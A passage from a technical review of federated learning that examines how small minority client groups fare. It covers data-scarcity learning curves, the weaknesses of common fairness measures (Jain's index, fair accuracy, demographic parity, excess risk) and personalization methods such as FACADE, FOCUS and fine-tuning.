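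The network had two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. The basic schedule was ten rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, so if the server draws clients independently every round, about 35% of them never take part. Clients took ten training steps per round on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, and they added noise to protect privacy. The paper plots median test accuracy over five runs but doesn't list the values. Accuracy generally rose with the number of images per client on both datasets. Federated averaging and a variant with an extra correction step did best when clients had few images. A method in which clients send a gradient at every step caught up with them on MNIST once clients had a few hundred images. On CIFAR-10, that method improved sharply with more data and was the most accurate when clients had the most images.

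Privacy noise makes these curves hard to interpret as evidence about the datasets. Each client adds noise in inverse proportion to its number of images, so small clients add the most. In the paper's theory, leaving out constants and logarithms, a client with n_i images contributes as much information as the smaller of

n_i and n_i² μ²/d

examples without noise, where d is the number of parameters and a smaller μ means stronger privacy. When the second quantity is the smaller one, halving a client's images reduces its contribution to a quarter. Part of the rise in accuracy as clients gain images may therefore come from the falling noise, and a larger network suffers more from the noise than a small one. The theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss and does not strictly cover these networks, but the noise they receive follows the same rule.

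A second experiment divided the full training sets among 100 to 1,000 clients. All the methods became less accurate as the number of clients grew, although the total number of images stayed the same. In federated training, 7,500 images held by 15 clients may therefore produce higher accuracy than 7,500 held by 100, and learning curves from ordinary training probably underestimate the accuracy loss for a small group whose data is scattered across clients.

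### Other explanations for the difference

When a small network already labels 98.8% of digits correctly, doubling its error lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points. This ceiling effect explains why data shortages look harmless in most MNIST experiments, but it does not fit the study by Jung and colleagues, where average MNIST accuracy was 81.6%, leaving plenty of room for a visible loss. If too few training rounds had already kept the error high in that study, cutting the data would barely change it.

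Differences between networks cannot explain the whole gap between the datasets. In *Analytic Learning of Convolutional Neural Network For Pattern Recognition*, the same design, with one convolutional layer, scored 89.5% on MNIST and 49.5% on CIFAR-10. The choice of network does strongly affect the slope of the curve, with exponents of 0.1 and about 0.5 for different networks on CIFAR-10 images. Small details can matter too. In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, a convolutional network did much worse than simpler similarity-based methods on small portions of CIFAR-10, but it outperformed them once batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals between layers, was added.

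Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as mirrored or cropped ones. It gives a small group more varied examples without new data. The same paper reports that a network trained with mirrored images reached 93.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that adding random crops and blanked-out patches raised this to 96.0%. With an exponent of 0.47, getting the same improvement from data alone would take almost three times as many photographs. Mirroring suits photographs better than digits, because a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2. A study that augments only one of its datasets therefore also changes the effective amount of data.

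Pretraining, or training first on a large general collection, can change the comparison even more. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) fitted power laws on four datasets and found that the error on CIFAR-10 depended unusually strongly on the amount of pretraining data, with an exponent of about 10. That exponent implies that doubling the pretraining data would cut the error about a thousandfold, so it more likely reflects a sudden improvement over a narrow range. Even so, a minority that starts from a pretrained network may need far fewer photographs than these estimates suggest.

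The two datasets were also shifted in different ways. Rotating the digits by a range of angles made each group more varied. Pope and colleagues applied four kinds of change, including rotation, to pictures of printed letters. This raised the estimated dimension from 1.8 to 6.1, and the number of examples needed generally rose with it. A rotated MNIST minority therefore has a harder task than the plain MNIST curves imply. Darkening photographs by different amounts adds some variety too, but probably less, so on this count the gap between the two datasets should have been narrower than the plain curves suggest.

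### Medical and language data

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have equal or nearly equal numbers of images per class and mostly correct labels, so their error floors are close to zero. Real tasks often have a high floor. For history books, 0.41 of the 0.54-star error in the example above would remain no matter how many reviews the model had. Extra data can do little for such a group, and comparing error ratios would make its shortage of data look harmless.

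Medical images can also have flatter learning curves than the CIFAR-10 classes. With the exponent of 0.20 that Rolf and colleagues fitted for patients aged 55 or over, halving the loss would take 32 times as many images of them. Local models trained on the intensive-care records described earlier, by contrast, became competitive after about 3,000 stays. Neither figure could have been predicted from results on digit and photograph datasets.

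Language has many rare words and expressions, so the findings on rare examples probably apply to it, although Feldman and Zhang tested only images. They expect any technique that limits memorisation to disproportionately harm under-represented groups, and privacy noise is one such technique. The book review results suggest that text from other groups can make up for much of a group's shortage of data. Those results come from a simple classifier and may not hold for a dialect whose vocabulary the majority does not use.

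For a new task, the majority's data give a more reliable estimate of the accuracy loss from limited data than either toy dataset. A network of 30 ordinary hospitals and two unusual ones can train the same model on smaller and smaller random samples of the ordinary hospitals' scans, down to the number of scans the two unusual hospitals have. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy the model loses from the small sample alone, using the task's own kind of image and network. This estimate assumes that the minority's scans are about as hard to learn from as the majority's, which the two hospitals can check by comparing their own model's error with the curve.

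## How is fairness between client groups measured?

Researchers use about a dozen measures of fairness, and these can rank the same two models in opposite orders. If 30 ordinary hospitals and two unusual ones train models together, they can know exactly how accurate the models are and still disagree about whether the unusual hospitals are treated fairly. Most of the measures start from each client's accuracy. Others compare a model's answers for different groups, or compare a group's result with what it could have had otherwise.

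### Measures based on accuracy

Let a_i be client i's accuracy on its own test data with whichever model it uses, and let ā be the average of a_i over all N clients. For a known group j, A_j is the average accuracy of its clients. The accuracy gap is the highest A_j minus the lowest, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest A_j.

Three other measures work without knowing the groups. The standard deviation of client accuracies is

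σ = √(((a_1 − ā)² + … + (a_N − ā)²)/N).

Worst-10% accuracy is the average accuracy of the tenth of the clients with the lowest accuracy. Jain's index, which dates from 1984 and originally described how evenly users share a resource, is

J = (a_1 + … + a_N)² / (N (a_1² + … + a_N²)).

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all clients have the same accuracy. Mukhtiar and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, but with N clients its minimum is 1/N, which occurs when only one client gets any answers right.

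In one hypothetical network of ten clients, eight get 80% accuracy and two get 50%. In another, all ten get 50%.

| Measure | Eight clients at 80%, two at 50% | All ten at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 74% | 50% |
| Accuracy gap | 30 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0 |
| Jain's index | 0.974 | 1 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Worst-10% accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Fair accuracy (defined below) | 0.667 | 0.667 |

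No client is better off in the second network and eight are much worse off, yet it gets a perfect score on the accuracy gap, the standard deviation and Jain's index. Worst-group and worst-10% accuracy are the same in both networks.

There are still reasons to measure differences in accuracy between groups. Biswas and colleagues argue that a difference in features, such as scanner brand, should not lower prediction quality for members that contributed equally to training. Two hospitals that supplied as much data as everyone else can reasonably object to a 30-point gap, even if the network has helped them, and worst-group accuracy does not measure that gap. Its advantage is that a network cannot raise it by making other groups worse off.

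### A low spread can come from low accuracy

The problem in the invented example also occurs in real experiments. In *FedPCD*, Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri (2026) compared 11 training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. They divided each dataset among 100 clients with random mixtures of classes, at three levels of inequality, and had 5% or 10% of the clients take part in each round.

To protect the worst-served clients, one method, Agnostic Federated Learning (AFL), gives more weight to those with high losses. It had the lowest standard deviation of client accuracy in all six CIFAR-100 settings. But its average accuracy was only 5.64% to 14.55%, compared with 18.33% to 36.47% for the best method, and client accuracies cannot differ by much when they are all low. In the hardest setting, AFL had 0% accuracy on the worst-served tenth of clients.

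Jain's index partly corrects for this. It can be rewritten as

J = 1/(1 + (σ/ā)²),

so it depends on the standard deviation relative to the average, and multiplying every client's accuracy by the same factor leaves it unchanged. AFL had the lowest or second-lowest Jain's index among the ten existing methods in each of the six CIFAR-100 settings, although its standard deviation was the best in all of them. The correction does not help when accuracy is low and exactly equal, as in the second invented network.

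Irshaid and colleagues propose FedPCD, which is designed to protect clients without lowering average accuracy. The server computes the usual average of the clients' updates, then looks for the direction closest to it along which every client's loss should fall by at least a small set amount. If the average already meets this condition, the server uses it unchanged. The condition also covers clients that took part in the previous ten rounds, so when 5% of clients take part in each round, it covers about 43% of all clients on average instead of 5%.

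On CIFAR-10 with the most unequal mixtures and 10% participation, removing this memory lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 59.3% and worst-10% accuracy from 58.0% to 29.7%. The full method had the highest average accuracy in all 18 settings and the highest worst-10% accuracy in 17. The comparison slightly favours FedPCD because these counts use the best of six values of its main parameter in each setting, while the other methods kept one configuration per dataset.

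In the remaining setting, on Fashion-MNIST, an older method, FedLF, had a worst-10% accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 63.2% at best for FedPCD. FedPCD had the higher average accuracy, at 87.9% compared with 87.0%. FedLF would therefore be the better choice when accuracy for the worst-served clients matters most, and FedPCD when average accuracy does.

Once plain federated averaging has converged on clients split into one majority and one minority group, any small change to the model that helps one group harms the other. The server therefore cannot find an update direction that meets FedPCD's condition. Only separate parameters for the two groups, or a larger model, can reduce the conflict. The proof that FedPCD converges assumes that this conflict never arises.

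### Small groups and small test sets

The standard deviation shrinks when the disadvantaged group is small. If two groups are each uniform inside and the minority has a share q of the clients, then

σ = (accuracy gap) × √(q(1 − q)).

The standard deviation of accuracy across clients falls as the minority group gets smaller, even when the minority's disadvantage stays the same. A 30-point gap between the groups gives a standard deviation of 12 points when the minority is a fifth of the clients, 7.3 points when it is two clients out of 32, and 3.0 points when it is one in a hundred.

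Jain's index is even less sensitive. If a model fails on every minority image and the other clients all have equal accuracy, the index is 1 − q. With two minority clients out of 32, it is therefore still 0.94. In the earlier example of 65% and 35% accuracy, it is 0.987. Someone unfamiliar with the index could easily mistake either figure for near-perfect fairness.

Worst-10% accuracy comes closer to the minority's true accuracy in that example. A tenth of 32 clients is about three, so the measure averages the two minority clients and one majority client. The result is 45%, ten points above the minority's true accuracy, while the client at the 10th percentile has an accuracy of 65%.

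Chance also affects these measures. If a model has a true accuracy of 77.5% for each of 100 clients, and each client tests it on 100 images, the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points by chance, and the worst tenth of the clients will appear to get about 70%. In the experiments by Irshaid and colleagues, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images come to 100 per client. When the clients' mixtures of classes were most similar, FedPCD's best result was an average of 77.5%, a standard deviation of 4.7 points and a worst-10% accuracy of 69.2%. Nearly all of that spread could be chance, so small differences between methods on these measures are not good evidence that one is fairer.

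Measuring accuracy over a whole group reduces the noise. Biswas and colleagues give all clients in a group the same test set, rotated the same way as their training images, so even a two-client minority has thousands of test images. In a real network, a minority group of two hospitals may have only a few hundred labelled scans in total, and the group's accuracy should then be reported with a margin of error.

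### FACADE's fair accuracy

Biswas and colleagues wanted one number that would reward both high accuracy and small gaps. They introduced it with FACADE, their method for training partly separate models without a central server. With k groups, their fair accuracy is

λ × (average of A_1, …, A_k) + (1 − λ) × (1 − accuracy gap),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. They chose λ = 2/3 to put slightly more emphasis on accuracy.

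With two groups, this choice has a consequence that is easy to miss. Let H be the higher group accuracy and L the lower. Then

fair accuracy = (2/3)(H + L)/2 + (1/3)(1 − H + L) = 1/3 + (2/3) L.

H cancels out because a one-point gain for the better-served group raises the first term by a third of a point and lowers the second by the same amount. With two groups, fair accuracy is therefore worst-group accuracy on a different scale, which is why the two invented networks both score 0.667.

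The formula reproduces the scores that Biswas and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10, with 30 clients holding upright images and two holding upside-down ones, FACADE's minority accuracy of 60.0% gives a score of 73.3%. DEPRL, a method in which each client keeps its own last layers, has a minority accuracy of 52.6%, which gives 68.4%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with 20 clients in one group and four in the other, minority accuracies of 64.1% and 56.1% give scores of 76.1% and 70.7%. The paper's shared-model baseline, EL, scored 60.8% on CIFAR-10, so by the formula its minority accuracy must have been about 41%.

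The new scale makes differences look smaller and low scores look higher. The 7.4-point difference between FACADE and DEPRL on CIFAR-10 becomes 4.9 points, and a model that guesses at random among ten classes scores 40%. Fair accuracy reaches its maximum of 1 only when every group has 100% accuracy, although Biswas and colleagues state that it does so when the groups do not differ.

With other values of λ or more groups, the score can fall when a group improves. The best-served group's accuracy has weight λ/k − (1 − λ), which is negative when λ is below k/(k + 1). This threshold is 2/3 for two groups and 3/4 for three. With three groups and λ = 2/3, a ten-point improvement for the best-served group lowers fair accuracy by 1.1 points if the other groups' accuracy doesn't change. For two groups, reporting the minority's accuracy conveys the same information more clearly.

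### Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

Another family of measures comes from research on discrimination in decisions such as lending. These measures compare a model's answers between groups. Let Y be the correct answer and Ŷ the model's answer, with 1 as the positive one ("grant the loan" or "tumour"), and let S be the group, which can be a demographic group or a set of clients. Three measures are common:

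- The demographic parity difference is |P(Ŷ = 1 given S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 given S = 0)|, the difference in how often the two groups receive a positive answer.
- The equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison only among cases whose correct answer is positive. It is the difference in true positive rates.
- The equalized odds difference also compares the false positive rates, and is usually the larger of the two differences.

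To satisfy equalized odds perfectly, a model must make each type of error equally often in both groups. Demographic parity requires much less because it does not take the correct answers into account.

Suppose that a tumour detector examines 100 patients from each of two groups, and that half of the patients in each group have a tumour. In the majority group, it flags 45 of the 50 patients with tumours and five of the 50 healthy ones. In the minority group, it flags 25 of the 50 with tumours and 25 of the 50 healthy ones. The detector flags 50 patients in each group, so the demographic parity difference is zero, even though its accuracy is 90% for the majority and 50%, the level of chance, for the minority. The equal opportunity and equalized odds differences do detect the gap, and both are 0.4.

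Equal opportunity can also miss a problem. If the detector flagged 45 of the minority's 50 tumours and also 40 of its 50 healthy patients, the equal opportunity difference would be zero, although accuracy for the minority would be only 55%. The equalized odds difference would be 0.7.

Demographic parity can also show a difference when a model makes no errors. If 5% of the patients at one clinic have a tumour and 30% at another, a perfect detector has a demographic parity difference of 0.25. A perfect model would show such a difference in any federated network with label skew.

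For tasks with more than two classes, researchers combine the differences for each class in several ways. Biswas and colleagues add them up, whereas FeDa4Fair, a benchmark for testing fairness methods, takes the largest. In the first tumour example, the same model has an equalized odds sum of 0.8 and a maximum of 0.4, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match. If the classes are equally common in the test data, accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so the equalized odds sum over ten classes is at least ten times the accuracy gap. A 30-point accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 therefore gives an equalized odds sum of at least 3, but the demographic parity sum could still be zero.

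A model that guesses at random for everyone gets a perfect score on all these measures, as Biswas and colleagues point out. In their experiments, DEPRL had better parity and odds scores than FACADE but was less accurate. They attribute DEPRL's low accuracy to overfitting, because each client trains its last layers only on its own data.

These measures are most useful when the positive answer is something people want or need. Accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as one error each, whereas equal opportunity shows whether one group's tumours go undetected more often. Demographic parity is useful when the recorded answers are unreliable, for example when past loan officers wrongly rejected many applicants from one group. It also needs no correct answers, so a network can compute it on unlabelled data.

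### One model or two, with the labels reversed

*Advancing Personalized Federated Learning*, the 2023 study in which the researchers swapped the minority's labels for odd and even characters, used all three measures. On each, using two models was fairer to the 1,736 majority and 382 minority clients than using one. Even with the strongest privacy noise, the two models had smaller differences between the groups than a single model trained without noise.

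With the labels swapped, however, no single model that ignores group membership can be accurate for both groups. If such a model recognizes rotated characters as well as upright ones and is right 90% of the time for the majority, it is right 10% of the time for the minority. The two groups can have equal accuracy only at 50%.

The same case shows that a model can satisfy demographic parity while getting every minority image wrong. Suppose a model always follows the majority's rule, answering 1 for even characters and 0 for odd ones, and half of each group's characters are even. It answers 1 for half of the images in both groups, so the demographic parity difference is zero, but the equal opportunity difference is 1, the largest possible value.

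The study reports fairness only in charts of the differences between groups. It doesn't give each group's accuracy, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from higher accuracy for the minority group.

### Servers that find a model fair when clients do not

A server that calculates fairness over the whole network can miss unfairness at individual clients. Suppose two clients of equal size use a shared model to approve loans. At the first, the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and at the second it approves 40% of men and 60% of women. Across both clients it approves half of each group, so the server measures no difference, even though the gap at each client is 20 percentage points. Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2026), in *FeDa4Fair*, call this an "illusion of fairness".

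To test how methods cope with such conflicts, the researchers built federated datasets in which clients have different biases. One uses American census records to predict income, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients. The researchers deleted some records to strengthen existing differences, until a model trained on any single client's data had a demographic disparity above 0.09. Demographic disparity is the largest difference between how often a group receives a given prediction and how often everyone else does. The disparity was larger by sex for 22 clients and by race for the other 29.

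The study then compared each state's own model with a shared one. Plain federated averaging increased the disparity by race and by sex for most states. PUFFLE and Reweighing, two methods designed to reduce unfairness, were set to correct for sex. Both lowered the disparity by sex for all states, but for most states the disparity by race remained higher than under the state's own model. A state whose main disparity was by race would therefore have gained less from joining than the figures for sex suggest.

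In a second set, the states differed in which racial group had the largest disparity. Joining the federation harmed small groups most, particularly Alaska Natives and American Indians and people in the category "Others". After federated training, "Others" had the largest disparity in more states, and PUFFLE and Reweighing strengthened this pattern.

The comparison with local models is the most useful feature of the study by Heilmann and colleagues, but two things limit how far its results apply to minority groups of clients. The groups are people within each client's data, so a state does not correspond to a group. The researchers also measured disparity instead of accuracy, so a state whose disparity rose may still have received a more accurate model. Separately, they warn that the altered data no longer represent the real states.

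These measures are also unreliable for small groups. When the researchers divided Wyoming's records among five clients, two had a racial disparity of 1.00, the maximum possible, in the correct answers themselves, before any model was trained. This is probably because some racial groups contained only a handful of people. Any fairness score for a small client should therefore come with the number of people it is based on.

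### Excess risk

Equal accuracy is a questionable goal when one group's task is harder. If the two unusual hospitals have an old scanner that produces blurred images, there may be no model that is as accurate there as at the other 30. The network could then close the gap only by lowering accuracy at the other hospitals.

Chu, Xie and colleagues, in *FOCUS*, propose comparing each client's loss with the best that is possible for its data. The excess risk of client i is

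(loss of the model that client i uses) − (lowest loss any model could reach on client i's kind of data),

and the unfairness of a network is the largest difference in excess risk between any two clients. Suppose that the lowest possible loss is 0.2 for ordinary hospitals and 0.6 for the ones with the old scanner, and that the models they use have losses of 0.3 and 0.7. Every hospital has an excess risk of 0.1, so the network counts as perfectly fair despite the difference of 0.4 in loss.

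FOCUS, the training method of Chu and colleagues, lets each client belong partly to several clusters, each with its own model. Each client starts with equal weights on all the models. In every round, it multiplies each weight by e^(−loss), where the loss is that model's average loss on the client's data, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With two models whose losses stay at 0.5 and 1.5, the weight on the better one rises from 0.5 to 0.73 after one round and 0.95 after three. The client trains its own copy of every model, and the server averages the clients' copies of each model using these weights. To make a prediction, a client combines the outputs of all the models using the same weights.

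For linear models with one outlier among E clients, plain federated averaging provably leaves an unfairness of at least about R²(E − 2)/E, where R is the distance between the outlier's best parameters and everyone else's and the inputs have a variance of 1. With ten clients and R = 1, this bound is 0.8. In a simulation of this case, federated averaging had an unfairness of 0.958 and FOCUS 0.001. The proof assumes that FOCUS finds the optimal clusters and models, so it doesn't account for how much worse the outlier's model may be when it learns from little data.

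The method was also tested on images, with ten clients each holding a tenth of the data. In the MNIST test, two clients had digits rotated 90 degrees and one had digits rotated 180 degrees. In the CIFAR test, three clients had upside-down images.

| Method | MNIST, average accuracy | MNIST, unfairness | CIFAR, average accuracy | CIFAR, unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 95.3% | 0.094 | 92.9% | 0.365 |
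| Federated averaging | 92.9% | 0.363 | 90.8% | 0.537 |
| AFL | 88.5% | 0.220 | 90.1% | 0.514 |
| q-FFL, strongest setting | 68.5% | 0.253 | 56.5% | 0.421 |

Like the standard deviation, this measure can improve while accuracy falls, as the last row shows. At its strongest setting, q-FFL, a method that gives extra weight to clients with high losses, had CIFAR accuracy 34 points lower than federated averaging but a better unfairness score. By this definition, a network is perfectly fair if every client is equally far from its best possible loss, however large that gap is.

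Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real data, so Chu and colleagues estimate it by training a model on the pooled data of all clients in the same true group and measuring its loss. This is reasonable for a large group, but a small one has too little data to train a model close to the best possible. By the earlier estimates for CIFAR-10, a strong network's error at least doubles when its training data shrink from 50,000 images to 7,500. The estimated lowest loss for a small minority would therefore be too high, and the minority's excess risk would look too low because it would leave out the disadvantage that comes from a shortage of data.

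The results for a single outlier are also hard to interpret. With only one rotated client on CIFAR, the unfairness under FOCUS was 1.739, almost five times the figure for three rotated clients. Because the score is an absolute difference, it could be high because FOCUS performed badly for that client or because the stand-in model, trained on the client's 5,000 images, was poor.

### Gain over training alone

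With that stand-in, a group's excess risk answers a slightly different question from the one Chu and colleagues had in mind. It compares the group's loss under federated training with the loss of a model trained only on the group's own pooled data, and so measures whether the group would have been better off on its own. The same comparison is possible with accuracy:

gain of group j = (A_j with the model it gets from the network) − (A_j with models trained only on its own data).

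The second term can refer to local-only models, or to one model that the group's clients train together. Local-only models are the right comparison for a hospital that would otherwise work alone. For two unusual hospitals that already know of each other, the right comparison is a model they train together, because together they have twice the data.

None of the accuracy measures above shows what a client could achieve by training alone. In the first invented network, the two clients at 50% would be right to stay if they could reach only 35% alone and right to leave if they could reach 60%, but the table would be the same in both cases. In the second network, if the eight clients that might have had 80% could reach 70% alone, each would lose 20 points by taking part, even though the network scores perfectly for equality. The gain over training alone is therefore the measure that matters most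 to a group deciding whether to join. Heilmann and colleagues similarly note, in discussing fairness, that clients harmed by a shared model have little reason to continue.

Few experiments on fairness report how much accuracy clients gain or lose compared with local-only training. Biswas and colleagues compared FACADE with three methods, and Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD with ten, but none of these was local-only training. Jung and colleagues also left it out when they compared fairness under IFCA and IFCA-MIR, and they made that comparison only on MNIST and FEMNIST. Yu and colleagues came closer by counting the Reddit users and CIFAR-10 clients for whom a local-only model was more accurate, but the count does not show how much accuracy those clients lost.

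A client can also gain a lot over its local model and still have poor accuracy. In the rotated CIFAR-10 experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, local-only models reached 34.0%. A client that got 50% from a shared model there would gain 16 points but still get half its predictions wrong. The size of the gain also depends on how well the researchers trained the local models, since poorly trained ones inflate it. A group with very little data gains from almost any shared model, so its gain is not very informative unless reported with its accuracy.

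## Can a small group use the majority's data and keep a model of its own?

A small group can share most of a network with everyone else and keep only the last layers for itself. The early layers of an image network (the core) detect patterns that are useful for most photographs, so they can learn from every client's images. The last layers (the head) turn those patterns into an answer and can learn from one group's images alone. FACADE, a method by Biswas and colleagues for networks without a central server, trains a shared core and a separate head for each group. In tests, the minority's accuracy was far higher than with a fully shared model, but it still fell as the group became smaller.

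### How FACADE trains one core and several heads

The user first chooses k, the number of heads. Every client stores one core and k heads, and each round has four steps:

1. Each client gets four random neighbours, different ones every round.
2. It receives a core, one head and that head's number from each neighbour. It averages all the cores with its own, but averages a head only with heads that have the same number.
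3. It attaches each of its k heads to the averaged core in turn, calculates the loss on a small batch of its own images, and picks the head with the lowest loss.
4. It trains that head and the core for ten steps and sends both to its neighbours.

Clients in IFCA choose between whole models in the same way, but its groups share nothing. FACADE also needs less communication, because a client sends each neighbour one model and one extra number, whereas IFCA's server sends every client k models.

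Changing the neighbours gives two minority clients a chance to exchange a head, which might never happen if the neighbours were fixed. With 32 clients and four random neighbours each, the two are neighbours in about 13% of rounds, or roughly 155 of the 1,200 rounds in the CIFAR-10 experiments. In the other rounds, each trains the minority's head alone.

### Accuracy on upside-down photographs

For the tests with 32 clients and upside-down CIFAR-10 images, Biswas and colleagues used a network with about 120,000 parameters, with three convolutional layers as the core and one final layer as the head. They compared FACADE mainly with EL (epidemic learning), which trains one shared model by averaging with random neighbours, and DEPRL, whose clients share a core but keep private heads. The table gives test accuracy in percent at the end of training, for the majority and then the minority:

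| Upright and upside-down clients | Images in the upside-down group | EL | DEPRL | FACADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 25,000 | 64.0 / 63.8 | 55.5 / 55.5 | 69.5 / 69.6 |
| 24 and 8 | 12,500 | 69.1 / 54.8 | 57.4 / 54.2 | 71.6 / 66.8 |
| 30 and 2 | 3,125 | 72.0 / 38.8 | 58.5 / 52.6 | 73.3 / 60.0 |

With two minority clients, FACADE's advantage over the shared model is 21 points. The majority pays nothing for this, and even gains 1.3 points. (The 41% inferred earlier for EL's minority comes from its best fair-accuracy score at any point in training, and 38.8% is the final figure. For DEPRL, one passage in the paper gives 55.4% instead of 52.6%.)

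The other datasets show a similar pattern. In the Imagenette experiment, 24 clients shared only 9,469 training images. With four clients in the minority, minority accuracy was 64.1% with FACADE, 56.1% with EL and 42.6% with DEPRL, while majority accuracy was 0.6 points lower with FACADE than with EL. On photographs of 41 mammal species, with two minority clients out of 16, minority accuracy was 59.6% with FACADE, 49.7% with EL and 45.9% with DEPRL. Because this task was harder, the head also included the last two blocks of the network.

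How much a separate head helps depends on the kind of shift. When Biswas and colleagues applied colour filters instead of rotating the images, EL did reasonably well for every group, and FACADE's fair-accuracy score was less than a point above that of the best alternative. They suggest that a filter leaves shapes intact, so ordinary layers adapt to it easily. Jung and colleagues darkened photographs, a similarly mild change, which makes it more likely that a shared model would have served their CIFAR-10 minority well. When one group held vehicles and the other animals, the two-client minority reached 51.2% with FACADE and 48.1% with DEPRL, while EL did not converge.

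### The accuracy a small group still loses

When the minority shrinks from eight clients to two, its images fall from 12,500 to 3,125 and its accuracy under FACADE drops by 6.8 points, even though the core still learns from all 50,000 images. Groups of equal size have almost the same accuracy, so the two orientations are equally hard and the majority and minority results can go on one curve. FACADE's error is 40.0% for a group with 3,125 images, 33.2% with 12,500, about 30.5% with 25,000 and 26.7% with 46,875. Each doubling of a group's own data cuts its error by roughly a tenth.

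That curve reflects two effects. A smaller group has fewer images to train its head, and it has less influence on the core, which learns mostly from upright photographs. A comparison with DEPRL suggests that most of FACADE's loss comes from the head. Each DEPRL head always learns from one client's 1,560 images, so the size of the group can affect it only through the core. Between the first and last rows of the table, minority accuracy falls by 2.9 points for DEPRL and 9.7 points for FACADE. The comparison is rough, because a head that overfits its client's images may hide differences in the core, and DEPRL also keeps each client's neighbours fixed.

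Infrequent averaging between minority clients may add to the loss. With eight minority clients, each has at least one minority neighbour in about 66% of rounds, compared with 13% with two. The two clients in the smallest group therefore train for long stretches on their own images before they average with each other. On CIFAR-10, each client passes through its data about 60 times in all. More neighbours, or a server that averages the heads every round, might recover some of the loss.

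Biswas and colleagues did not measure how much the majority's images contributed, because they did not train a comparison model using only the two clients with upside-down images and their 3,125 images. FACADE's convergence proof does not show this contribution either. It follows the proof for IFCA, and its error bound grows as 1/p^2.5, where p is the smallest group's share of the clients, without accounting for any benefit from a shared core.

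DEPRL's private heads overfit, yet it scores best on the parity measures. With two minority clients, its equalized odds difference was 0.068, compared with 0.149 for FACADE and 0.369 for EL, but it was less accurate than FACADE by 7.4 points for the minority and 14.9 points for the majority. The paper defines equalized odds difference as a sum over the ten classes, but EL's 33-point accuracy gap between the groups would then give at least 3.3. The printed values fit an average over the classes, which is how *Enhancing Fairness in Decentralized Learning with Clustering-based Personalization of Models* (Trinca, 2024), the master's thesis that introduced FACADE, combines the differences for demographic parity. As averages, the scores are close to the accuracy gaps of 5.9 points for DEPRL, 13.4 for FACADE and 33.2 for EL.

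### How many heads, and what happens when a group gets none

The user has to guess k, the number of heads. Biswas and colleagues tested one to five heads on CIFAR-10 with three groups of 20, 10 and 2 clients, whose images they rotated by 0, 90 and 180 degrees. With one head, FACADE is the same as EL, and the two-client group reached 40.8%. With two heads, two of the groups tended to share one. Three heads gave the best accuracy for every group except the largest. Four or five did almost as well, because the spare heads usually went to clients of the largest group. A spare head splits the data of the group that uses it, but a large group has enough data to split. So it is safer to choose too many heads than too few, at least when each client has 1,500 images.

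Clients usually settled on a head quickly. In the same three-group setting, the two minority clients had done so after 18 rounds, and all the groups had after 42. But sometimes one head did better early on, when the models' predictions were still close to random, and every client in two different groups picked it. The unused head then received no training and never caught up. This happened more often when the groups differed more in size, although Biswas and colleagues call it rare. In the worst case, the minority gets the same accuracy as with the shared model.

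They recommend starting with a few rounds in which all heads have the same parameters, so the core learns something useful before the heads compete. This made failures much less frequent. They also suggest rerunning the training with a different random seed. In a real network, where nobody knows the true groups, a head that no client uses would be a sign that a run had failed.

### Fine-tuning the shared model

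A simpler way to keep a model of one's own is to train the shared model a little further on one's own data. The blood-pressure problem shows what this does. Start from the majority's estimate and move, at each step, a fraction η of the remaining way to the group's own average. After t steps, the weight on the majority's estimate is

(1 − η)^t.

With 900 majority and 100 minority patients and group means 0.5 apart, the ideal weight on the majority's data was 0.28. If the weight on the majority starts at 1 and each training step cuts it by 10%, it reaches 0.28 after 12 steps. After 50 steps it is 0.005, and the majority's data has almost no influence on the model. Choosing the number of steps therefore has the same effect as choosing the mixing weight.

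Ditto, another method, has each client minimise its own loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between its parameters and the shared ones. If the loss is half the squared distance from the group's average, this puts a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on the shared estimate, so λ = 0.38 would be right in the example. With a neural network there is no formula for the best λ or the best number of steps. A client has to find them using held-out data, and a small group has little data to spare for this.

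Fine-tuning has one advantage over clustering because the shared model learns from everybody's data before any client adapts it. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, compared the two on American census records, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as clients. One task was to predict whether a person has a job. In most states, only about 10% of the records were of non-White people with jobs, and about 35% were of White people with jobs. Models that states trained alone had the largest gaps between the two racial groups in how often they predicted a job. Federated averaging narrowed the gaps, fine-tuning narrowed them further, and the clustering methods did slightly worse than plain averaging. Yang and colleagues explain this by the fact that a cluster contains fewer records of non-White people than the whole network does.

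When they instead compared men and women, who were about equally common in the data, clustering and fine-tuning both improved accuracy and narrowed the gap relative to federated averaging. On a third task, predicting income, every kind of joint training improved accuracy over training alone but widened the gap between men and women. These results concern demographic groups within each state, so they show how fine-tuning uses scarce data but don't measure its benefit for a minority of clients. Yu and colleagues' adaptation results for Reddit users come closer to measuring that benefit.

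### A few shared models with soft assignment

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, train a small number of complete models, three in their main experiments, and let every client contribute to all of them. Their algorithm is called FedFew. Each client trains all K models on its own data and sends back K updates and K losses. If client i has loss L_ik on model k, the server calculates

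S_i = the sum over k of e^(−L_ik/μ)

and gives client i's update to model k a weight made of two factors. The first is e^(−L_ik/μ)/S_i, which is largest for the model that already fits the client best. The second is proportional to 1/S_i, which is largest for clients that no model fits. The constant μ sets how sharp the weights are. After training, each client keeps the model with the lowest loss on its data.

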